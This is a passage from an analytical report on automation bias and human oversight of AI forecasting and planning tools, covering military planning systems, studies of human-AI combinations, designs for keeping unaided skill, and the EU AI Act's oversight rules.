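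Scale AI describes a system whose software agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions and compare courses of action. The machine would then war-game plans as well as draft them. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Indo-Pacific Command was about to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff plays against a simulated enemy. The contractor claims that planning is 36% faster. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the plans got better.

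Other projects overlap with this one. The Army's research laboratory has spent more than four years helping to develop COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, and has tested it in a large field experiment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds.

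### The case for speed

Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that the side that can sense, decide and act faster will win future wars, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026). A plan loses value as the situation changes. If the enemy will reach the river in a day, a good plan that takes two days to write is useless.

Faster planning at headquarters can also give the units that carry out a plan more time to learn it. US Army planners have a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to those units. Suppose a force has to move in 36 hours. If the staff plans for 24 hours, the units get 12. If software cuts the staff's work to six hours, the units get 30, which is enough to make their own plans, rehearse them and find problems such as a bridge too narrow for their trucks. The units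 may then understand the plan better, though officers at headquarters may understand it less well.

If software checks the fuel and the distances, the staff could keep the same deadline and use the time saved to play more war games and consider what the enemy might do. This is probably the strongest argument for the tools, but it depends on headquarters using the time that way.

Militaries may use machine forecasting to cut staff. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs because they can disperse more easily and are harder for an enemy to detect. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They want the Pentagon to try this at one headquarters first. They acknowledge that a small staff may cope badly if it loses a network link or a section chief in a crisis. Another risk is that officers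 will get less practice producing information, which is partly how they learn to coordinate it. An officer who has never worked out how long a convoy takes to cross a river may not notice when someone else's estimate is wrong.

Two retired servicemen who spoke to Navy Times had similar worries. John Spencer, a former Army officer, said that commanders will never have perfect information. Jon Macaskill, a former Navy SEAL commander, said that people who served in the wars after 2001 know how quickly a situation can go wrong, and that this judgment leaves with them when they retire. The depot also loses its first manager's judgment when that manager retires.

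### Few wars and a thinking enemy

Military forecasts are hard to check because there are so few comparable cases. The National Hurricane Center makes hundreds of forecasts in a season, while few commanders will see even five operations that resemble each other. Suppose a model gives each of five operations an 80% chance of success, and three succeed. Three or fewer would succeed 26% of the time if the forecasts are right, and 81% of the time if each operation really has only a 50% chance. Five operations are therefore too few to tell a good model from a poor one.

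A simulation can supply any number of cases, but they all share the same assumptions. If a staff simulates a plan 10,000 times and it succeeds in 83% of the runs, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point. But if every run assumes that enemy reserves need 48 hours to arrive, and they actually need 24, the 83% may be badly wrong, and more runs won't correct it.

An opponent also has a reason to make the forecast fail, whereas a hurricane takes the same path whether or not anybody predicts it. Suppose convoys can reach a town by two roads, and the enemy can block only one of them each night. In the past it has blocked the north road eight nights in ten, so a model recommends the south road and predicts an 80% chance of getting through. If the enemy works out that the convoys follow the model, it will block the south road every night, and none will arrive. A planner who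 chooses the road by tossing a coin each night would have done worse on the historical data, but gets half of the convoys through on average whatever the enemy does.

This is an adversarial form of performative prediction. It also gives the enemy a reason to deceive the model. An opponent who wants the convoys on the south road could conspicuously block the north road for a few weeks so that the model learns to expect blockages there.

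Enemy deception can fool people as well as forecasting models. But an officer who has just played the enemy in a war game has at least considered what the enemy wants the staff to believe. A model trained only on past movements has no equivalent step unless someone adds one, for example by simulating an enemy who adapts.

### Limits set in advance

*Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) argues that the military decision cycle is shrinking. US officers have long learned to think of decisions as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide and act), devised by the Air Force strategist John Boyd. White, who works at the US Army War College, thinks the first three steps are collapsing into a prediction, which triggers an action automatically when the machine's confidence passes a preset level. The commander sets the conditions under which the machine acts, but no longer decides whether to act.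 The system may predict what will happen without anybody understanding why.

White fears that two such systems could trigger each other. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered most of the loss the same day, but a war that started this way might be harder to undo.

White's clearest current examples are automatic defences that have only seconds to respond. Staff planning next week's supplies have time to think, and he names no system that carries out a campaign plan without human approval. For planning, his article is better read as a warning about what the habit could lead to.

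White wants commanders to set the required confidence themselves, close to certainty in a tense crisis and lower in a fast defensive fight. The reasoning resembles the cost-loss rule. Let W be the cost of acting on a false prediction, M the cost of failing to act on a true one, and p the probability that the prediction is true. Acting costs (1 − p) × W on average and waiting costs p × M, so acting is better when

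p > W/(W + M).

A commander might use a model's estimate of the probability of an invasion to decide whether to move a reserve brigade to the border. In a crisis, moving it needlessly might provoke the war it was meant to prevent. If that would be nine times as bad as being caught unprepared, the move is justified only when the probability of invasion is above 90%. Once the war has started, a needless move mostly wastes fuel. If that is only a ninth as bad as being unprepared, the threshold falls to 10%.

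The rule works only if invasions the machine rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and there are too few invasions to check. An enemy who can feed the system false signals can push its confidence above any threshold. If the brigade moves and no invasion comes, nobody can be sure whether the forecast was wrong or the move deterred the enemy, just as nobody could tell from the depot's log whether its flood warnings had been false alarms.

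White also proposes that commanders make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, install "circuit-breakers" that alert them to possible deception, and have special teams try to fool their own systems. A further safeguard is random audits, in which staff reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind a machine-made plan. The audits matter most for people's judgment, because the other measures mainly limit what the machine does. The audits would take up some of the time the machine saves, and White offers no evidence yet on how often a staff would need one.

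### More need for judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI will make people more important in war. Goldfarb is one of the economists who divided decisions into machine prediction and human judgment, and the argument treats the two as economic complements, like bread and butter. People buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Similarly, when AI makes predictions easier to produce, organisations make more of them and need people to decide what each one means for the goals of the war.

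*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sorts military tasks by how much data is available and how hard it is to define success.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

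In "Prediction and Judgment," Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay classify planning as a task with good data but difficult judgment, though they also say that poor data and difficult judgment are most likely during military operations. Planning how to move spare parts between bases in peacetime comes close to having both good data and clear judgment. A plan for a campaign against an enemy nobody has fought before is much closer to the conditions they expect in military operations. They expect a clever opponent to respond to good machine predictions by changing the problem, and to use disinformation and political division to attack the judgment that guides the machines.

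The argument is persuasive that armies will need more judgment, but it doesn't show that they will have it. Judgment takes many years to develop, and the tools that increase the need for it may also take away the practice that builds it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that a commander's intuition develops through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it. They also worry about many staffs using the same model. If two headquarters both rely on a model that omits the bridge, asking the second to check the first one's plan won't help.

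Operational art is the skill of turning strategic aims into coordinated action, and it includes testing whether assumptions are false. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) accepts that AI can support this work and even imitate parts of it, but warns against relying on it uncritically. He wants officers to learn to use AI in simulated planning exercises, with compulsory periods of reflection to counter automation bias and strengthen independent judgment.

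Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn to plan. The Small Wars Journal article reports that AI helped novice planners produce more and apply doctrine more deeply in a war game at the US Army's staff college in November 2025. But the experiments on mathematics students suggest that students who plan well with AI may not plan well without it. Another objection to Hochfellner's proposal is that the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

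### Does experience help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether pictures of aircraft showed their own country's planes or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the planes hidden. In most of these rounds, they then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had been tested either a lot or only a little, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

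People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from it, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. People were less likely to change their answers if they had done better in the practice rounds, and more likely if the task was harder.

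These figures count every changed answer, whether or not the change was a mistake. Some of the advice was correct, so the experts' 16% could mean that they resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results at the top of the scale are based on few people. The participants were members of the public, and their experience was with AI in general, not with military work.

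In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

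Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials, and conclude that the cadets' training had not made them less averse to algorithms. This second result is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the comparison includes 516 cadet trials. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of those rounds. If so, many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

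The evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice looks stronger, but the cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77% correct against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of these differences, but people who choose a military academy may also differ in ways the questionnaires didn't capture.

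The task also differs greatly from planning. In the easier rounds, a careful person could see the right answer in each picture, but a plan's chance of success can't be observed. The experiment tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a problem that the machine hadn't mentioned. An officer would make the second kind of mistake by approving Plan A without asking what happens if the bridge is lost.

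## Which ways of working keep people able to judge outcomes?

A headquarters that wants its officers to notice the bridge in Plan A could ask them to estimate the plan's chances before they see the software's estimate of 85%. A retailer could ask the same of its planners. There are many other ways to divide the work between people and forecasting software. To choose among them, an organisation needs to know how accurate its decisions will be now, how often people will catch the software's errors, and how well people could do later without it.

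Making accurate decisions, catching forecast errors and staying able to judge without a forecast can be conflicting aims. A depot manager who always follows an excellent flood forecast will usually decide correctly but will never catch an error. Ignoring the forecast every other week would keep the manager in practice, but some stock would get wet. Researchers have usually measured accuracy, sometimes error-catching, and seldom unaided skill.

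### When people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), or about two points on a task where scores typically vary by 10.

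The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One team used the same experimental design for two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

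Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, planners who lose skill would make worse forecasts and also get worse at choosing which machine forecasts to reject. This explanation is untested, and an AI's mistakes may simply be easier to see in a picture of a bird than in a hotel review.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment was more likely to have been lucky (a form of the optimizer's curse). But luck can't explain much of the loss where the AI was far ahead, as it was with the hotel reviews.

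The pattern is the same with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may differ in other ways. Few of the older experiments had tried dividing the work, and in over 95% of the older systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Neither analysis measured what happened to people's skill afterwards.

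### Forecasting before seeing the machine's answer

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's answers along with each X-ray. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it.

| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
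|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the right answer is clearer there. The radiologists who diagnosed first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so diagnosing first doesn't seem to have added much time.

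The radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about one in 20 of those that disagreed with the AI, although the AI alone was right 94% of the time. Diagnosing first helped them avoid some of the AI's errors but also led them to reject most of its corrections. Confidence may partly explain this. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right.

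In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue. Their final estimates gave about as much weight to the AI's figure as to their own independent assessment, whether or not the AI's figure would improve the estimate. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. The radiologists mostly kept their own answers and the pathologists mostly averaged theirs with the AI's, but neither habit depends on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

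The best reason to ask planners for an independent forecast may be that it leaves a record. A retailer can score its planners' first forecasts against sales, much as the Weather Service's western region scored its offices against the guidance. The scores show which products the planners forecast better than the software does, and whether their unaided forecasts are getting worse. The planner benefits too, because someone who has just written down 300 has a reason to investigate when the software forecasts 600.

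### Prompts that make people think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept a machine's answer. The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

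| People who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people without AI. The prompts closed slightly less than half of that gap, and no prompt was clearly better than the others.

Since overall accuracy barely changed, the prompts must also have led people to reject some good suggestions. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right about a meal, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time if they had to think first. If the same rates applied to 1,000 sales forecasts, of which only 5% were wrong, the prompts would lead people to correct about 10 more bad forecasts and spoil about 48 more good ones.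 The prompts would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about five times as much harm as a spoiled forecast, which could easily be true for floods but probably isn't for milk sales.

The designs that reduced people's reliance on the AI the most were also the ones they liked least. A planner who sees the same prompt 300 times in a morning may learn to click through it, which an experiment with 26 questions can't show. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test people without the AI afterwards, but there is some reason to hope that prompts would prevent a loss of skill, because assistants that withheld the answer did so in other experiments.

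### Why explanations often fail

In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, even though knowing why a machine gave an answer would seem to help people spot a bad one.

The meal experiment suggests a reason. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise an ingredient, such as the rice on a plate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anybody who compared the list with the picture could have seen that the rice was missing, but when people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, 64% of their answers matched its wrong ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

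Explanations may work better when they identify information the machine doesn't use. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. People tended to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked, so they followed it too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. Similarly, the friend in Meehl's example needs to know that the formula for cinema visits ignores broken legs, but doesn't need to understand the formula itself.

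Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. But they report this only for the comparison with people working alone, where the gain can grow simply because people accept more of a good machine's answers.

### Ranges and probabilities

Giving a probability with a forecast can help people decide whether to act on it. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw how uncertain the temperature forecast was made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, and the uncertainty information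 reduced this reluctance. Recommending an action didn't help by itself, but people made the best decisions when they got both a recommendation and the uncertainty information.

Showing people how confident a machine is doesn't always help. Buçinca and colleagues told some people when the AI was unsure, and they did no better than those who got only an explanation. This may be because a person who learns that an AI is 60% sure about a meal still has to find the right ingredient, whereas a road manager can compare a probability of ice directly with the cost of salting.

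Ranges also help people judge results afterwards. If the software forecasts sales of 600, a week with sales of 500 looks like a failure. If it forecasts 450 to 750, with an 80% chance that sales will fall inside the range, 500 is unremarkable. The planner can also check the software over time. If the ranges are accurate, about four results in 20 independent forecasts should fall outside them. The chance of nine or more is only about 1%, so nine misses would be good evidence that something is wrong. But this check is slow, and a range won't reflect a shop closure next Monday if the software doesn't have that information.

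### Overrides for what the model doesn't know

A company can let planners change a forecast only when they can name something the model has left out, such as the closure of the shop across the road. A feeling that 600 is too high wouldn't qualify. Many existing changes would probably fail this test. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) analysed six data sets from a range of industries and found that planners' changes improved the forecast only about half the time. The changes could still improve forecasts on average if the helpful ones were larger than the harmful ones.

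Requiring people to give a reason on a form has two drawbacks. A baker who can tell from the feel of a Saturday morning that bread will sell well may have real information but be unable to explain it on the form. Other people will learn which reasons are accepted and may give those instead of their real ones.

A company could instead limit planners to the parts of a forecast adjustment they are good at. Van der Staak, Basten and colleagues (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at judging whether a forecast should go up or down and how far to lower it, but not how far to raise it. This fits the optimism that Fildes and Goodwin had found at British companies. The researchers used these results to build a method called *Light-touch forecasting*, which performed about as well as more traditional methods with much less work from planners.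 In an online experiment, it cut the time people spent planning by 38%, but the published summary includes no test of whether planners could still notice a bad forecast.

### Combining judgment with a model by rule

People often give the wrong weight to a machine's forecast, so a company can use a formula to combine it with the planner's own forecast. The simplest formula is an average. *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) recommends averaging the two forecasts over letting people combine them by judgment. If the software predicts sales of 600, the planner independently predicts 700 and the shop sells 660, the average of 650 is closer than either forecast.

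Experts' forecasts can improve a machine's forecast considerably even when they are less accurate than it is. Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), in *Predictably Unpredictable?*, studied seasonal products that change every year. A machine-learning forecast had 24% less error than the experts' judgment, and adding the experts' forecasts to it reduced the error by a further 14%.

But an average gives a careless planner as much weight as a careful one. It also wastes good information. If a planner knows that a hotel has ordered 200 extra cartons, the final forecast will include only 100 of them.

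Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, propose a method called Human-Guided Learning, in which planners say only that a special event is coming and the model works out what the event will do. The forecast is

a + b × (machine forecast) + c × (event),

where "event" is 1 if the planner has marked one and 0 otherwise. The software picks the values of a, b and c that best fit past sales, and re-estimates them after each period. A related method, integrative judgment learning, replaces the 1 or 0 with the size of the planner's change, so the software learns how much of the planner's number to believe.

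Suppose a shop near a stadium sells 50 extra cartons of milk on match days, but the planner always expects 200 extra. The software, which doesn't know about matches, predicts 600 cartons. The planner then expects 400 extra for a cup final, and the shop sells 100 extra.

| Method | Ordinary match (650 sold) | Cup final (700 sold) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner changes the forecast | 800 | 1,000 |
| Average of planner and software | 700 | 800 |
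| Integrative judgment learning | 650 | 700 |
| Human-Guided Learning | 650 | 650 |

Both learning methods correct the planner's exaggeration, but only Integrative Judgment Learning can use the planner's knowledge that a final is bigger than an ordinary match. Human-Guided Learning would need a separate category for finals and enough past finals to learn from.

*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application that reprints the study, gives the results of testing the methods on students, who forecast an invented sales series with occasional jumps, and on data from a large retailer. The researchers divided each method's average error by that of a forecast that simply repeats the last value, so lower scores are better.

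| Method | Students, steady sales | Students, noisy sales | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | – | 1.02 |
| People change the forecast | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Average of the two | 0.43 | – | – |
| Integrative judgment learning | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Human-Guided Learning | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The students were scored only on periods with a jump, and they knew when one was coming. When sales were noisy, Human-Guided Learning did worse than integrative judgment learning, possibly because the researchers counted any change to the forecast as marking an event. A student who changed the forecast by two units in an ordinary period would therefore have distorted the model as much as one who wrongly expected a large jump.

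The retailer's figures come from nearly four million weekly forecasts between February and September 2020, when the pandemic gave planners plenty of information that the software lacked. The planners' changes made the software's forecasts slightly worse. But when the researchers fed those same changes into the learning methods, the error fell below that of the software alone, so the planners seem to have known something useful.

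Some of this gain may not come from the planners. The values a and b also correct any steady bias in the machine's forecast, and the retailer had only just introduced its software. The researchers didn't include a version that corrects the bias without using the planners' changes, so we can't tell how much the planners contributed. They also applied the methods to past data, and planners who knew that the software would reinterpret their changes might have behaved differently.

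The approach can also extend to deciding how much to order. The *Management Science* survey describes a method by Flicker that turns a manager's forecast into a corrected range of likely demand, which software then uses to choose how much to stock. Across eight experiments, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was compared with.

### Does the planner still understand?

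Human-Guided Learning uses a planner's knowledge but does little to maintain it. The planner near the stadium has to notice that a match is coming, which keeps up the habit of watching for events. But the software estimates the match's effect on sales, so the planner may go on believing that a match sells 200 extra cartons even if it doesn't. In situation awareness terms, the planner still has to perceive events but no longer has to project their effects.

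This matters most when something happens for the first time. The software can't estimate the effect of an event with no history, so in the first week of a pandemic somebody has to guess the size of the change. A planner who has spent five years ticking boxes will have had little practice at this.

The method does help the organisation in one way because, as Brau and colleagues point out, it records knowledge that otherwise exists only in planners' heads. A planner who retires leaves behind a list of events and their measured effects, whereas the depot's first manager left no such record about the yard drain.

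Planners could also learn from integrative judgment learning if the software later showed them their estimate of an effect next to the measured one. A planner might read, "You expected to sell 200 extra, and the shop sold 50 extra." The method already collects the estimate, so this would add little work.

There is some evidence that people and models can learn from each other. The *Management Science* survey reports that Te'eni and colleagues built a system in which people and a model exchanged feedback while classifying messages from cybersecurity forums. Both improved over eight rounds. But the people might have improved through practice alone, and classifying messages isn't forecasting. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on combining human and machine forecasts, lists this kind of mutual learning as a significant gap in the field.

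### Practice without the aid

The experiments on these arrangements say little about what people could do if the machine went away.

| Study | Accuracy now | Catching errors | Unaided skill later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: own answer first | About the same | Perhaps slightly better | Not measured |
| Buçinca and colleagues: thinking prompts | About the same | Better | Not measured |
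| Joslyn and LeClerc: uncertainty information | Better | Not measured directly | Not measured |
| Brau and colleagues: learning from planners' cues | Better | Not measured | Not measured |

Airlines have worried about unaided skill for longer than most employers. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues had found that how well pilots flew by hand was related to how much they had done it recently, which gives this advice some support. But the researchers didn't assign pilots to practise, and pilots who like flying by hand may both do more of it and be better at it.

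Hand-flying may also be the wrong skill to concentrate on, because pilots who rely on automation seem to lose more of their thinking skills than their manual skills. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, the pilots had more trouble with tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments than with hand-flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The study is small and can't show that mind-wandering caused the problems, but it suggests that pilots need to practise working out where they are as well as flying by hand.

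For a planner, the equivalent of flying by hand is working out a forecast before looking at the software's. Typing an order by hand but copying the software's number would not practise that skill. Planners can also practise more safely than pilots. A pilot who flies a real approach by hand takes a small risk with the passengers, whereas a planner can compare even a very bad forecast with the result while the shop orders from the software's forecast as usual. A military staff could likewise war-game a plan by hand before opening the software's assessment, if it has the time.

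### Leaving routine forecasts to the machine

All of these arrangements take up people's attention, and many forecasts may be best left unreviewed. Suppose a planner has ten hours a week to review 600 forecasts, or one minute for each. If the software handles 570 alone, the planner has 20 minutes for each of the other 30, which is enough to call a shop or ask the marketing team whether a promotion is still going ahead.

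Planners can use the cost-loss rule to decide which forecasts to review. If a minute of the planner's time costs 0.50 and a bad milk order wastes 20, a one-minute review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.5% chance of finding and fixing an error. The threshold is higher in practice because reviewers also make good forecasts worse.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) makes a similar distinction between routine forecasts and strategic ones, which deserve more human review. Its example of a strategic forecast is how much data centre space Google will need. Google has to plan the buildings years ahead, and running out of room for its computers would cost much more than leaving some space empty. Such forecasts are rare, so reviewing them carefully takes little time each year. The short-range, uncertain forecasts that people improved least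 in the experiment by Revilla and colleagues are good candidates for automation.

Losing some skills may be acceptable too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) worry less about people getting slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about broad abilities such as critical reasoning. Forecasting next Tuesday's milk sales is a narrow skill, much like mental arithmetic. Noticing that a forecast makes no sense is a broader ability that planners need for every product.

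The strongest objection to automating routine forecasts is that people learn what is normal from routine cases. A planner who sees only the 30 hardest forecasts each week may lose their sense of what an ordinary week looks like. Snellman makes a similar point about an athlete, who can't play only in the big games. Planners may also resist automation, because people are more willing to use a forecast when they can change it.

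A retailer could meet much of the first objection by having the planner forecast a random 20 of the 570 automated products each week without seeing the software's numbers. At three minutes each, this would take an hour a week and produce about 1,000 comparisons a year between the planner, the software and actual sales. It would keep the planner in practice and show whether the planner's unaided skill was declining. It wouldn't catch many individual mistakes, because each bad forecast would have only about a 4% chance of being sampled. To catch those, the retailer would still need something like an automatic alert when an order is far from the previous week's.

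## What do rules on human oversight require, and can people meet them?

A retailer can decide for itself whether its planners should practise without their software. But governments have begun to write rules about what people using a forecast must be able to do when a bad one could cause others to be injured or lose their jobs. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk.

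### Article 14

The Act's oversight rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. A likely example is an AI system that forecasts the pressure in a city's water pipes and recommends closing a valve before a main bursts. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that makes such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the engineers who oversee it must be able to:

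- (a) understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The maker can do a lot to help engineers understand the model's limits. If the model has no data on roadworks, the engineers need to know, because a digger can burst a pipe that the model rates as safe. To spot an anomaly, an engineer also needs a rough idea of what the pressure should be at that hour, which usually comes from experience.

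The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of it. Training doesn't prevent the bias, so an engineer could pass a test on it and still approve a bad forecast. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on the makers of AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A maker can put a warning on the screen, but the water company decides how many valves an engineer watches.

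To interpret the output, the engineer has to know, for instance, whether a 30% chance of a burst refers to the next hour or the next day. Applying the cost-loss rule also requires information that the clause doesn't mention, namely what a burst would cost and how many homes would lose water if the valve closed.

The power to stop the system can be hard to use, though it is easy to grant. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops, but stopping a pressure forecast doesn't change the water pressure. The engineer still has to decide about the valve, now without a forecast. Unaided judgment matters most then, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check that the engineer can still judge well without the forecast.

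### Which planning tools are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, recruitment and the evaluation of employees, according to ITCKO's *EU AI Omnibus*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the classification depends on a system's purpose and on how an organisation uses it. A sales forecast for ordering milk isn't high-risk, but a system that used the same forecast to rate shop managers could be. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

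| Use of the forecast | Likely status | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering milk, or moving a depot's stock before a flood | Not high-risk | – |
| Estimating how many nurses a hospital needs | Not high-risk by itself | – |
| Evaluating individual nurses | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Protecting a water supply from burst mains | High-risk if it is a safety component (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
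| Predicting which patients a treatment will help | Probably high-risk, as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Planning a military campaign | Outside the Act | – |

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't bind anyone yet, and most demand planners and depot managers will never come under it.

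### Duties of the organisation using the system

The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and report to the authorities.

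"Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no limit on how many forecasts one engineer may have to review in an hour. The IAPP reports that companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it proves they have oversight. Logs may not be good evidence of oversight either. If mains burst mostly in January, a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted that month's logs by August. Automatic logs also record what the system did but not what the engineer would have predicted without it.

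### US federal agencies

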